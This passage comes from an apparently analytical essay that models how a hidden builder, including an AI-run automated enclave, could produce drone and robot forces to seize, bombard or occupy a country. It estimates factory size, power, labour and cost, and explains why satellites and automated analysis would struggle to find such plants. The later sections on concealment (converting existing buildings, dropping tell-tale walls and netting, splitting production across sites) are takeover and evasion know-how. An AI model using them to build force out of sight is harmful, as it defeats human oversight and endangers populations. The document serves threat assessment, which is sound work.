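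Shortages of equipment and parts could also slow growth. Binder acknowledges that the machine tools needed to make robots are in short supply. Denain and Rivière think the tightest limit for humanoids is the supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current reducer production would allow only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every suitable reducer went into humanoids. The occupation force would take 40 per cent of that. Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030.

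Some of Binder's readers think advanced computer chips would be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips would be a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he had not investigated them in detail and could have missed a shortage hidden inside a larger industry.

The economists Jones and Tonetti object more generally that a few tasks that resist automation can limit total output, however fast machines do everything else, because every task in their model is essential. Binder answers that people freed from other work could do the remaining tasks. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

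This is a good answer for a national economy, but a weaker one for anyone who needs secrecy. A plant that used to employ 20,000 people would still need about 1,000 if people did a twentieth of the work.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that robots will take over the last few tasks soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, discuss when AI could keep itself running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10 per cent within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

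Lee's main reasons are the difficulty of making good hands, the cost of repairs, and knowledge that exists only in experienced workers' heads, such as which settings a particular chip-making machine needs. He also mentions small delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still have not. Cotra replies that AI could learn missing skills by trial and error, and that companies have a strong incentive to train it on the most valuable jobs. They are arguing about a harder goal than building an army, since a usurper could still hire people and buy chips. Lee thinks AI could run a society that relies on human manual labor a decade or more before robots could replace that labor.

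Repairs could matter more to growth than Lee's other objections. One commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up?* compared a robot working 20 hours a day to a car driven a million miles in three years. If the number of robots would double every year with none wearing out, it would take about 3.6 years to double if they lasted two years on average. If they lasted only one year on average, they would wear out faster than they could be replaced.

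### From 10,000 robots to 200,000

The number of doublings needed to grow a force to a larger size is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two sizes. Going from 10,000 robots to the 200,000 in the occupation case is a twentyfold increase, or 4.3 doublings. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time in years gives the total time.

| Doubling time | Basis | Years to reach 200,000 |
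|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Growth in humanoid production, 2022 to 2025 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, and Binder's for a mature automated economy | 4.3 |
| 2 years | Roughly Binder's estimate with some output consumed | 8.6 |
| 6 years | Most recent doubling of the world's robots | 26 |

The six-month figure comes from Denain and Rivière, who warn that the growth started from a tiny base and reflects demand for research and publicity more than for useful work. They think a surge in demand as strong as in wartime could double production of established types of robot every 10 to 16 months, with ordinary human managers in charge. So a doubling time of about a year may not require robots that build themselves.

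Buying the world's whole output of humanoids at its third-quarter rate would supply an occupation force of 200,000 in just over three years. Starting with 10,000 robots would take 4.3 years, even if their number doubled every year, and they would have to spend nearly all that time building rather than guarding anything. Self-replication would be much more useful to someone who wanted millions of robots, because the next doubling after 200,000 would add another 200,000 in a single year.

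For the seizure case, doubling times hardly matter at all, because existing factories can already make 10,000 small drones in weeks.

### What automation removes and what it leaves

If Yelabuga were fully automated, about 4,600 robots running without a break could cover the hours of its 20,000 workers, assuming each worked 2,000 hours a year. At Binder's figures of $30,000 and 1 kilowatt per robot, the robots would cost about $137 million and draw 4.6 megawatts. The AI to direct them would need around 150 servers, which would cost about $65 million, including their share of a data centre, and draw another 1.8 megawatts.

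The total is about $200 million, roughly what the plant spends on a month's output of drones. The plant would need more robots if they had to stop to charge, but automation would still be cheap by military standards. It would also remove thousands of workers who could reveal the plant, and the dormitories that house them.

The production halls would stay almost the same size, since Yelabuga's original plan already had them running day and night, and each drone would need the same parts and explosive. The robots would also need electricity, spare parts and repair space.

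### Why a hidden enclave would grow differently

Binder's growth rates are for a closed economy that makes everything it needs, from steel to electricity. To be that self-sufficient, a secret enclave would need its own mines, steelworks, chip plants and power stations, which would make it much harder to hide than a drone factory. Any realistic enclave would buy most of what it needs from outside.

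A factory can grow faster by buying what it needs instead of making it. Yelabuga's monthly output doubled about every seven to nine months between 2024 and early 2026, faster than most of Binder's estimates for a whole economy, because the plant could import electronics and hire people. Such a plant can grow only as fast as its budget and suppliers allow, and national input-output tables contain little information about either.

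A model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* comes closer to an enclave. In it, investors put a steady sum each year into an automated sector that buys from the rest of the economy and reinvests everything it makes. If I is the yearly investment and g the sector's own growth rate, its capital after t years is:

- K = (I / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The automated sector would match the rest of the economy in about five years if 13 per cent of US output went into it each year. If only 0.1 per cent went into it, or roughly $30 billion a year, it would take about twelve years.

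The same formula shows how much of the sector's capital investors bought and how much the sector produced itself. The table uses a growth rate of 0.6 a year, close to Binder's estimate when plants run day and night and construction delays are included.

| Years since the start | Capital with $30 billion a year | Share paid for by investors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $41 billion | 73% |
| 2 | $116 billion | 52% |
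| 3 | $252 billion | 36% |

A smaller budget would shrink the dollar amounts but leave the percentages unchanged. For the first two years, most of the enclave's equipment would therefore come from purchases, even if its robots could make everything else from the start. A secret builder would buy most heavily when the project was easiest to stop. The open version of Forethought's scenario avoids this problem, because a robotics company can disclose the same purchases in its annual report.

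## The footprint of three forces, worked through

The estimating formula needs a production period for each force. Six months is enough for the small drones in the seizure case, and the bombardment case lasts twelve months by definition. For the occupation case, 24 months is a reasonable compromise, because a shorter period would need a much larger factory and a longer one would leave the oldest robots out of date. Dividing each force by its period gives the monthly output:

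- Seizure: 10,000 / 6 = about 1,700 small drones
- Bombardment: 60,000 / 12 = 5,000 long-range drones
- Occupation: 200,000 / 24 = about 8,300 robots

The occupation rate is the furthest from what anyone has achieved. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley has raised its forecast for China's humanoid shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000. The occupation case needs one builder to produce 100,000 a year.

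### Floor space for assembly

For humanoids, s was 7.8 square metres per monthly robot at Agility's planned rate, and two newer factories give one lower and one higher value. 1X's plant in Hayward, California, covers 58,000 square feet (about 5,400 square metres) and has capacity for 10,000 robots in its first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*, so its s is 6.5. UBTech's plant in Liuzhou, China, which started production on 12 September, has the same annual capacity but covers 14,000 square metres, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), so its s is about 17.

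UBTech's line finishes a robot every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, which is less than a year for one shift working 40 hours a week. If the line never stopped, it could make more than 50,000 a year, and s would fall to about 3. But UBTech shipped only about 1,000 humanoids of all models in the first half of 2026, so it has not yet shown that it can get the parts or the customers for even 10,000 a year.

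Plans for robot factories have so far predicted output poorly. According to Unitree's share prospectus, cited in Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), Figure and Agility each shipped about 150 robots in a year, the low end of the earlier estimates.

With s at 0.9 to 1.6 for small drones, 21 to 39 for the main buildings at Yelabuga and 6.5 to 17 for humanoids, the assembly space comes to:

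- Seizure: 1,667 × 0.9 = 1,500 m², and 1,667 × 1.6 = about 2,700 m²
- Bombardment: 5,000 × 21 = 105,000 m², and 5,000 × 39 = 195,000 m²
- Occupation: 8,333 × 6.5 = 54,000 m², and 8,333 × 17 = about 140,000 m²

### Workers

Building the seizure force takes about 20 people at TAF's output per worker and 150 at PDW's. Building the occupation force takes about 5,000 at the staffing Agility planned. 1X had a little over 200 employees for the same planned output, which would lower the number to 2,000, but it was still hiring and had not reached that output.

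The bombardment force needs far more people. If 20,000 people at Yelabuga make between 3,000 and 5,500 drones a month, making 5,000 a month takes between 18,000 and 33,000 people. That range includes the work of making airframes and other parts as well as final assembly. Ukrainian intelligence considered manpower the main bottleneck in Russia's Shahed production in July 2025, according to NV's *Russia expands Shahed drone plant in Tatarstan, satellite photos show* (2025). The most noticeable additions to the site at that time were dormitories.

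The number of workers matters more than their wages. According to a Ukrainian intelligence statement quoted by CSIS, Russia promised North Korean workers about $2.50 an hour for shifts of at least 12 hours. At that rate, 33,000 people working 300 12-hour shifts a year would cost about $300 million, a tenth or less of the cost of the drones.

### Electricity for assembly

Drone and humanoid makers rarely publish their electricity use, but the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys similar industries. EIA's *Electricity* (2025) gives each industry's demand in 2022, and EIA's *Enclosed floorspace and number of establishment buildings, 2022* (2026) gives its floor space. Dividing demand by floor space gives the electricity used per square metre.

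| US industry | Electricity (GWh a year) | Floor space (million m²) | kWh per m² a year | Average watts per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2,717 | 12.4 | 220 | 25 |
| Machinery | 22,442 | 94.6 | 237 | 27 |
| Fabricated metal products | 42,069 | 164.2 | 256 | 29 |
| Cars and light vehicles | 8,124 | 21.3 | 382 | 44 |
| Electronics, except chips | 14,586 | 33.3 | 439 | 50 |
| Plastics and rubber products | 71,359 | 89.4 | 798 | 91 |
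| Semiconductors | 14,215 | 8.4 | 1,700 | 194 |

Small-drone factories probably fall between aircraft and electronics factories in energy use per unit of floor space. A plant that moulds fibreglass and carbon-fibre airframes for long-range drones could use as little as an aircraft factory or as much as a plastics factory, which uses a lot of energy for heating and moulding. Robot factories probably fall between machinery and car factories. Multiplying these rates by the floor space gives an average power demand of 0.04 to 0.13 megawatts for the seizure case, 2.6 to 18 for the bombardment case and 1.5 to 6 for the occupation case.

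These averages include factories that close at night and at weekends, so a plant that ran 168 hours a week instead of 80 might use up to twice as much electricity. By the earlier estimate, replacing Yelabuga's workers with robots and the servers to direct them would add about 6 megawatts. Even so, assembly needs little electricity by industrial standards.

### The combined estimate

The table combines these figures with the costs and explosives from earlier sections. A small drone costs between $800, at a Ukrainian manufacturer's price, and $5,300, at Neros's, including a warhead and $300 of hardware for full autonomy. Long-range drones cost $50,000 to $80,000 each, so 60,000 of them cost $3 billion to $4.8 billion. Robots cost $16,000 to $30,000 each.

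| | Seizure case | Bombardment case | Occupation case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 10,000 small drones | 60,000 long-range drones | 200,000 ground robots |
| Months of production | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Assembly space (m²) | 1,500 to 2,700 | 105,000 to 195,000 | 54,000 to 140,000 |
| Space if the builder also makes most parts (m²) | 4,100 to 7,300 | 230,000 to 420,000 | 250,000 to 640,000 |
| Average electricity for assembly (MW) | 0.04 to 0.13 | 2.6 to 18 | 1.5 to 6 |
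| Workers | 20 to 150 | 18,000 to 33,000 | 2,000 to 5,000 |
| Explosive (tonnes) | About 10 | 3,000 to 5,400 | None in the robots themselves |
| Hardware cost | $8 million to $53 million | $3 billion to $4.8 billion | $3.2 billion to $6 billion |
| Total time, with preparation | 6 to 12 months | 22 to 51 months | 30 to 48 months |

The total time depends on what the builder starts with. A company with a working drone line needs only the six months of production. The high figure for the seizure case includes another six months to fit out a hall.

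Russia took ten months to reach regular production of long-range drones in existing halls. Adding a year of output gives 22 months, but only if the plant runs at full rate from the start, which Yelabuga did not. Building and equipping a new hall there took up to 21 months. Output then grew gradually. Ukrainska Pravda's *OSINT Report* (2025) says Russia was launching up to 500 Shaheds a month by July 2024 and almost 4,200 by March 2025, 18 months after regular production began. Allowing 21 months for building, 18 for growth and 12 at full rate gives 51 months, though launches are only a rough guide to production.

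Building the force for the occupation case takes 30 months if the builder converts a car plant in six months and reaches full output immediately. If it has to build a new plant in the West, preparation alone takes at least two years.

### Making the parts as well

The assembly figures assume that suppliers deliver motors, cells, circuit boards and explosives. At Yelabuga, including the linked facilities but not the newest warehouses raises s to between 46 and 84, about 2.2 times the figure for the four main buildings.

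The EIA survey allows a similar comparison for other industries. The whole US aerospace industry, including engines and parts, has 2.7 times the floor space of its aircraft factories. The ratio for road vehicles is harder to isolate. All non-aerospace transport equipment has 4.6 times the floor space of car assembly, but that category includes ships, trains and trailers, and excludes steel, tyres and chips. The table uses 2.7 for small drones and 4.6 for robots, so those two rows are much rougher than the one for Yelabuga.

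No plausible builder would make everything itself. The average US semiconductor factory covers about 22,000 square metres, at least eight times the area of the workshop in the seizure case, so making chips in-house would turn a small project into a large one.

Battery cells are easier to estimate because several studies have measured or modelled the energy needed to make them. *Energy Use and Environmental Impact of Three Lithium-Ion Battery Factories* (2025), a University of Debrecen study of plants in Hungary, used permits and energy reports that the government requires companies to publish. CATL, a Chinese company, expects its Debrecen plant to use 533 GWh of electricity a year to make 40 GWh of cells, or about 13 kWh for each kWh of capacity. Samsung's plant at Göd used about 19 kWh. With natural gas included, the totals were 35 kWh for CATL and 28 kWh for Samsung. CATL's figures are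 forecasts because its plant was still under construction, and the study worked out Samsung's capacity from the weight of its cells.

Davidsson Kurland's *Energy use for GWh-scale lithium-ion battery production* gives a higher estimate of 50 to 65 kWh of electricity per kWh of battery capacity. The occupation force needs 460 MWh of batteries, so making its cells would take between 6 and 30 GWh, depending on the estimate. Over two years, that averages 0.3 to 1.7 megawatts.

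Most of the energy used to make a battery goes into producing its materials. *Future energy demand for automotive and stationary lithium- and sodium-ion battery production* (Ihlbrock, Sehnal and colleagues, 2025) puts the cell factory's energy use at 25 to 36 kWh per kWh of lithium-ion cells. From mining onwards, the total is about 300 kWh for cells with iron phosphate cathodes and roughly twice that for one common nickel-based type. On those figures, the robots' batteries would take 140 to 280 GWh of energy in all forms, and a builder that made its own cells from bought materials would supply only a small part of it.

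A plant to make the cells would be small. *Battery gigafactory capex costs*, a survey of 40 projects by the consultancy Thunder Said Energy, gives averages of 70 workers and $80 million of investment per GWh of annual capacity. The occupation case needs 0.23 GWh a year, which at those averages would take 16 workers and $18 million, though a plant that small would be less efficient than those in the survey. Buying the cells would probably make more sense, since the Debrecen plant could make them all in about four days at its planned rate.

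Explosives are harder to make in-house. The floor-space figures exclude an explosives works, which would also need a lot of empty land because its buildings have to stand well apart for safety.

### Storage, transport and testing

Production figures also don't include the space that finished machines take up. The estimates here assume typical sizes and simple stacking, so they indicate only the rough scale.

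If each small drone needs a box of 40 by 40 by 15 centimetres, the whole seizure force takes up 240 cubic metres. It would fill about four 40-foot shipping containers and could be stored in a corner of the workshop that made it.

A Shahed is about 3.5 metres long with a wingspan of 2.5 metres. Stacked three high, with an equal area for aisles, a month's output of 5,000 would need about 29,000 square metres, and a year's output would need about 350,000. Storing the whole bombardment force in advance could therefore take two to three times the space of the assembly plant. Removing the wings would save some of that space. Yelabuga needs little of it because Russia uses the drones soon after they are made.

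Warheads need separate storage. CSIS identified an earth-covered magazine of about 830 square metres near the Yelabuga factory that was finished by September 2025, and what looked like a second one under construction in February 2026. They are the only structures of this type in the area, and Russia may use them to store warheads.

Storing 200,000 robots would take about 200,000 square metres, at one square metre each including aisles. A company that put the robots to work in warehouses and factories as it built them would need little of that space.

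Lorry traffic would be modest. If a lorry carries ten long-range drones, the bombardment case needs about 17 outbound loads a day, plus deliveries of parts. A lorry might hold 100 packed robots, so the occupation factory would send out about three loads a day, and the seizure force would need four or five loads in total. By comparison, CATL's permit for its Debrecen plant lists expected traffic of 350 lorries and almost 1,300 cars a day.

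Testing takes longer than moving the machines. Flying each of the 10,000 small drones for five minutes would take 833 hours, or more than six hours every working day for six months. If each robot were tested for 24 hours, about 270 would be under test at any time, which would need a hall, though not a large one.

Some Ukrainian brigades have to rework up to half of their drones. If half of a secret builder's drones were faulty and it could not repair them, it would need to make 20,000 to field 10,000. This would double every figure for the seizure case except the time.

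### Charging and maintaining an occupation force

Running the robots would take far more electricity than assembling them. At Binder's figure of 1 kilowatt per robot, 200,000 robots working 120 hours a week would draw an average of 143 megawatts. At half a kilowatt each, they would draw 71 megawatts. Either figure is at least eleven times the assembly plant's demand. About 57,000 robots would be charging at any moment, so the force would need at least that many charging points across the country.

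The factory would also have to keep working after it had built the force, to replace lost robots. A plant that takes 24 months to build the force can only just maintain it if the robots last 24 months on average. If they last 12 months, the owner needs a plant twice as large or must accept a force half the size. At the 2 per cent monthly loss used earlier, replacements would take up just under half the factory's capacity.

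### Familiar buildings of the same size

The workshop for the seizure case is about the size of an ordinary printing works. The average one in the United States covers about 2,600 square metres, according to EIA, and the country has more than 12,000.

The low estimate for the bombardment factory is close to one average US car plant, which covers about 104,000 square metres and draws about 4.5 megawatts. The high estimate is nearly two car plants. Making most parts on site raises the total to between two and four car plants.

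A large Amazon fulfilment centre has about 74,000 square metres of floor space. The robot assembly plant would be between three-quarters of that size and twice that size. If the builder made most of the robots' parts, the factories would together cover as much area as two to six car plants.

AI companies' largest sites draw hundreds of megawatts, much more than any of the three assembly plants would need. CATL's Debrecen battery plant will use an average of 61 megawatts, more than three times the highest estimate for drone assembly. Only charging the occupation force would stand out, using as much electricity as one or two Debrecen plants, and that would happen after the robots were on the streets.

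### How firm the inputs are

The inputs differ a great deal in quality.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Building areas at Yelabuga | Measured from satellite images |
| US factories' floor space and electricity | Measured in a government survey, with sampling error |
| Energy used by Samsung's battery plant | Calculated from a report to the Hungarian regulator |
| Output at Yelabuga | Claimed by unnamed reports and by Ukrainian intelligence |
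| Workers at Yelabuga | Estimated from dormitory capacity |
| Output of Neros and TAF | Claimed by the companies |
| Capacity of the PDW, Agility, 1X and UBTech plants | Company plans |
| Drone and robot prices | Mostly claimed by sellers, some estimated by Ukrainian intelligence |
| Size of each force and months of production | Assumed |
| Storage, lorry loads, test times and robots' power use | Assumed |

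The bombardment estimate is the firmest, because a plant of about that size exists and analysts have measured its buildings. The seizure estimate relies on companies' own output figures, but the machines are simple and many firms make them. The occupation estimate depends almost entirely on the announced capacity of new robot plants. If they reach only half of it, the assembly space needed doubles to between 108,000 and 280,000 square metres.

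### Which assumptions matter most

We can compare the assumptions by starting from a middle value of s and changing one thing at a time. The middle values are 1.25 square metres for small drones, 30 for long-range drones and 12 for robots.

The range for the size of each force comes from earlier evidence:

- Seizure: 2,800 drones with better guidance, or 20,000 if half are faulty.
- Bombardment: 1,800 drones a month to get 900 through defences that stop half of them, or 18,000 against defences that stop 95 per cent.
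- Occupation: 22,000 robots at the ratio of the US zone of Germany, or 400,000 at the ratio that gives a 75 per cent chance of success.

The production period is half or double the original. The assumptions about parts range from buying them all to making most of them, and all three cases use the US industry ratios.

| Assumption changed | Seizure (m²) | Bombardment (m²) | Occupation (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
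| None | 2,100 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Size of force | 600 to 4,200 | 54,000 to 540,000 | 11,000 to 200,000 |
| Production period | 1,000 to 4,200 | 75,000 to 300,000 | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Share of parts made in-house | 2,100 to 5,700 | 150,000 to 410,000 | 100,000 to 460,000 |

The size of the force affects the estimate most. Its high and low values differ by a factor of seven in the seizure case, ten in the bombardment case and eighteen in the occupation case, compared with four for the production period and between about three and five for parts. The cost, explosives and materials also change in proportion to it. Whether it would take 20,000 or 200,000 robots to control a country therefore matters more to the estimate than how efficient the factory would be.

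Making parts can still add more floor space than enlarging the force. In the occupation case, making parts raises the total to 460,000 square metres, while doubling the force raises it to only 200,000.

Building more slowly helps less than the table suggests if the machines have to be stored. Suppose the bombardment builder makes 2,500 drones a month for two years and launches them all in the second year. The factory shrinks by 75,000 square metres, but the stockpile peaks at 30,000 drones, which need about 175,000 square metres of storage, compared with 29,000 for a month's output at the original rate. The slower schedule therefore needs about 70,000 square metres more in total. For the small drones, a slower schedule would mean keeping a few shipping containers for another six months.

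## What satellites can detect

The assembly space for the three forces ranges from 1,500 square metres in the seizure case to almost 200,000 in the bombardment case. Any building in that range is large enough to see from orbit. Recognising it as a factory and working out what it makes are separate, harder tasks, because satellites show construction far better than they show what goes on under a roof.

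### Resolution, frequency and cloud

The American company Vantor, formerly Maxar, sells images with a resolution of 30 centimetres, meaning each pixel covers a square 30 centimetres across. In such an image, a Shahed parked outdoors would be about 12 pixels long and 8 wide. An FPV drone would take up one or two pixels.

Vantor says its ten satellites can photograph the same place up to 15 times a day and cover more than 3.5 million square kilometres a day at that resolution. At that rate, photographing all of the world's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land once would take about six weeks, even without clouds. Vantor's newest satellites see a strip only 10 kilometres wide, according to the University of Minnesota's Polar Geospatial Center, so somebody has to decide where to point them. In April, Vantor (2026) announced more satellites, which it says will let it photograph one place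 as often as every 15 minutes.

The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph nearly all land at least every five days, without having to be pointed at a particular site. The images are free, but each pixel is 10 metres across, and clouds spoil many of them. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues, 2026) studied the Warsaw region using clear images selected from only 65 dates between April 2019 and July 2025, or about ten a year.

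Radar satellites work at night and in any weather, including cloud, because they send out their own microwave pulses and record the echoes. The Finnish company ICEYE (2026) had launched 76 of them by July. It advertises a resolution of up to 16 centimetres, but its radar cannot image what is under a factory roof.

The table shows roughly how many pixels each assembly plant would fill if it were a single-storey building.

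| Force | Assembly space (m²) | Pixels at 30 cm | Pixels at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 1,500 to 2,700 | 17,000 to 30,000 | 15 to 27 |
| Bombardment | 105,000 to 195,000 | 1.2 to 2.2 million | 1,050 to 1,950 |
| Occupation | 54,000 to 140,000 | 600,000 to 1.6 million | 540 to 1,400 |

The two larger plants would be obvious even in the free images. The small workshop would be a blur at 10-metre resolution but clear at 30 centimetres. At Yelabuga, CSIS spotted two domed structures, of 2,200 and 900 square metres, that appeared between the main buildings in 2025. The larger is about the size of the workshop in the seizure case.

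### Seeing construction

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* illustrates what an analyst can learn from images of a building site. It follows the construction of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and compares the images with statements by its builder, Khazna. The planned building covers 100,000 square metres, about the same area as the smallest plant in the bombardment case.

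An image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards. A free Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image taken a month later shows that the line was the start of a road.

Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first promised to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

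Construction at this scale is slow enough to show up even in free satellite images. Large buildings at Yelabuga took three to thirteen months to put up, according to dates given by CSIS. With ten clear images a year, as in Warsaw, an analyst would see each building two to eleven times before its exterior was complete.

Converting an existing building leaves much less to see. Someone who rented a 2,000-square-metre workshop for the seizure case would change nothing on the outside. The 20 to 150 workers would need parking, and the finished drones would leave in four or five lorry loads, both of which would be normal for a small business.

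### Recognising a factory

The same study looked at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. It occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory, so it is hard to tell from the building's shape what is inside. The equipment around it is more informative. In an image from October 2025, the analyst identified three electrical substations, rows of cooling towers and chillers, backup generators and 12 gas turbines.

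Observers can estimate the site's power use from some of this equipment. Two of the substations looked about the same size, and the local utility had given the capacity of one as 150 megawatts, so the analyst inferred that the other could supply about as much. The utility's later figures matched this estimate. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

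These are good results, but the analyst already knew where Colossus was and what it did. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Smaller data centres in existing buildings may have no visible equipment. The study also warns that a similar building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

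By that rule, an analyst would probably mistake a drone assembly plant for a warehouse. Its heat would not identify it either. At the rates for comparable American industries, a drone plant would use between 25 and 91 watts per square metre, while the Ajman data centre has a planned capacity of 100 megawatts, or 1,000 watts per square metre. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a satellite that can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. It might make a data centre stand out, but a drone plant would look about as warm as any other working factory.

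Yelabuga is easier to recognise because it has a security wall, netting over the roofs and an earth-covered magazine. The wall and netting protect it from an enemy who knows where it is, so a secret builder would have good reason to omit them. The magazine would be harder to omit in the bombardment case, since thousands of tonnes of explosive need safe storage, but it could be far from the assembly plant.

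Dividing production among many buildings would make recognition harder still. If a network like Fire Point's built the bombardment force, each of 50 sites might cover only 2,100 to 3,900 square metres. An analyst could see all of them and have no reason to connect them.

### Working out what it makes

Analysts can struggle to identify what even a known weapons plant makes. CSIS has followed Yelabuga through years of images, yet it cautions that "imagery alone cannot confirm production rates or specific systems". Its analysts saw that workers put up sections of covered walkway in 2024 and took them down within weeks, but they could not explain why.

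The Chamjin missile factory near Pyongyang has been visible to American satellites since the 1960s. In July 2024, workers demolished three of its halls and began adding an annex to the largest one. *Mysterious annex at North Korean missile plant has analysts puzzled* (Höller, 2025) reports that outside experts did not know what the annex was for. Most of what they know about the factory's products comes from sources on the ground. A delegation from Burma visited in 2008, reported that the factory made Scud missiles, and photographed one. North Korean state media have published pictures of Kim Jong Un inspecting rockets and engine parts there.

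In a newer example, the Institute for Science and International Security published images in late November 2026 of a site under construction near Behjatabad, Iran, midway between two of the country's most important nuclear sites. According to Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, the site will cover about 19 square miles (49 square kilometres) and already has at least four tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and a possible explosives store. One outside analyst thinks it could be a missile base, but the institute says it cannot rule out a nuclear purpose.

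Visible work at Behjatabad began in December 2025, and the institute first described the site publicly nearly a year later. It took that long even though Iran is one of the most closely watched countries in the world and the site is about 18,000 times the size of the largest workshop in the seizure case. Governments may well have noticed the site sooner.

CSIS finds it difficult to assess the full purpose of Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex near Iran's Natanz nuclear site, from images alone. Iran's government has used this uncertainty in its own defence. President Masoud Pezeshkian agreed that images were not enough and called for international inspectors to check the site, although Iran was keeping those inspectors out at the time. The owner of a robot factory could likewise argue, correctly, that a photograph of its roof is not enough to establish the factory's purpose.

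### What automated analysis can do in 2026

People cannot examine every building in every image, so the chance of finding an unknown factory depends partly on software. Researchers have published accuracy figures for several related tasks, but none involves drone factories.

*Aperture* (Mondal, Batra and Mall, 2026) tests whether general-purpose AI models can name the type of facility in a satellite image. Its 800 images come from the United States, India and China, and each shows one of six types: coal power station, nuclear power station, oil refinery, gas terminal, steelworks or sewage works. The paper's system checks each image for typical parts, such as chimneys or storage tanks, and zooms in to look for small ones.

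They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a method's answers that are right) and recall (the share of real examples it finds):

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) used the same measure for ten types of infrastructure in images with 10-metre resolution. In the third study in the table, *Spatio-Temporal Detection of Photovoltaic Systems on Industrial Building Rooftops Using Satellite Imagery*, Bruch, Knoth and colleagues (2026) looked for solar panels on industrial roofs in Germany.

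| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mondal and colleagues | Name one of six facility types | F1 of 80% with an open model, 96% with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Guthrie and colleagues | Name one of ten infrastructure types | F1 of 58% overall, 85% for airports, 78% for data centres |
| Bruch and colleagues | Find solar panels on industrial roofs | Found 83.5%, with false alarms on 12.7% of roofs without panels |

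The method in the German study was more accurate on larger roofs. It correctly classified 80 per cent of roofs smaller than 500 square metres and 91 per cent of those larger than 2,500. Overall, it still made mistakes on about one roof in seven, even though solar panels lie in full view of the satellite.

The 96 per cent is impressive because nobody trained the model for the task, but it does not carry over to drone factories, for two reasons. First, all six types have distinctive outdoor equipment, while an assembly hall has little. When Mondal and colleagues digitally erased three typical parts from each image, the score for the right answer fell by an average of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Second, every image contained one of the six types, so the model only had to choose among them.

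Analysts can now adapt a search much faster than before. To recognise brick kilns that had switched to a cleaner design, Mondal and colleagues just added a written description of that design, and the average score across 100 converted kilns rose from 0.34 to 0.73. *Lens*, another system from 2026, lets users search satellite images for objects and scenes without training a model first. *Lens* reports that the same similarity score can mean different things in different areas, which would make it hard to rank results from a whole country. But if investigators exposed one secret drone plant with an unusual feature, they could start looking for others like it within hours.

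Intelligence agencies have adopted similar tools. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, uses a system called Maven to detect objects automatically. Its director, Frank Whitworth, said computer vision had helped analysts get through 40 per cent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) reports that the agency wants Maven to pick out anomalies as well as known objects. That should help analysts spot a new tunnel in an Iranian mountain, but it would help less with a new factory on an industrial estate, where another factory would not be unusual.

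### Why a blind search produces so many false alarms

Even an accurate detection method can produce mostly false alarms if its target is rare. Suppose a country has 100,000 industrial buildings, 10 of which are secret weapons plants, and a method flags 90 per cent of weapons plants and 1 per cent of ordinary buildings. It would flag 9 of the 10 plants and about 1,000 ordinary buildings, so fewer than one in 100 of its alarms would be real.

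In general, if a search covers w weapons plants and n ordinary buildings, and the method flags a share h of the plants and a share f of the ordinary buildings, then

- share of alarms that are real = (w × h) / (w × h + n × f)

For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the method would have to wrongly flag only about one ordinary building in 11,000. None of the methods in the table above has a false-alarm rate nearly that low.

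Real countries can have many more buildings than the example. The United States had just over a million warehouses and storage buildings in 2018, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) (*Warehouses were the most common U.S. commercial building type as of 2018*, 2021). Their floor space totalled 17.4 billion square feet (1.6 billion square metres) and averaged about 1,600 square metres per building, almost exactly the size of the smallest workshop in the seizure case. This count excludes factories, and EIA counted 26,707 buildings at food plants alone in 2022.

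The next table applies the formula to the American warehouses, again assuming, for illustration, that 10 weapons plants are hidden among them. The last row uses the error rates from the German solar-panel study.

| Search | Plants found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 buildings, 1% false alarms | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 million warehouses, 1% false alarms | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
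| 1 million warehouses, 12.7% false alarms | 8 | 127,000 | 0.007% |

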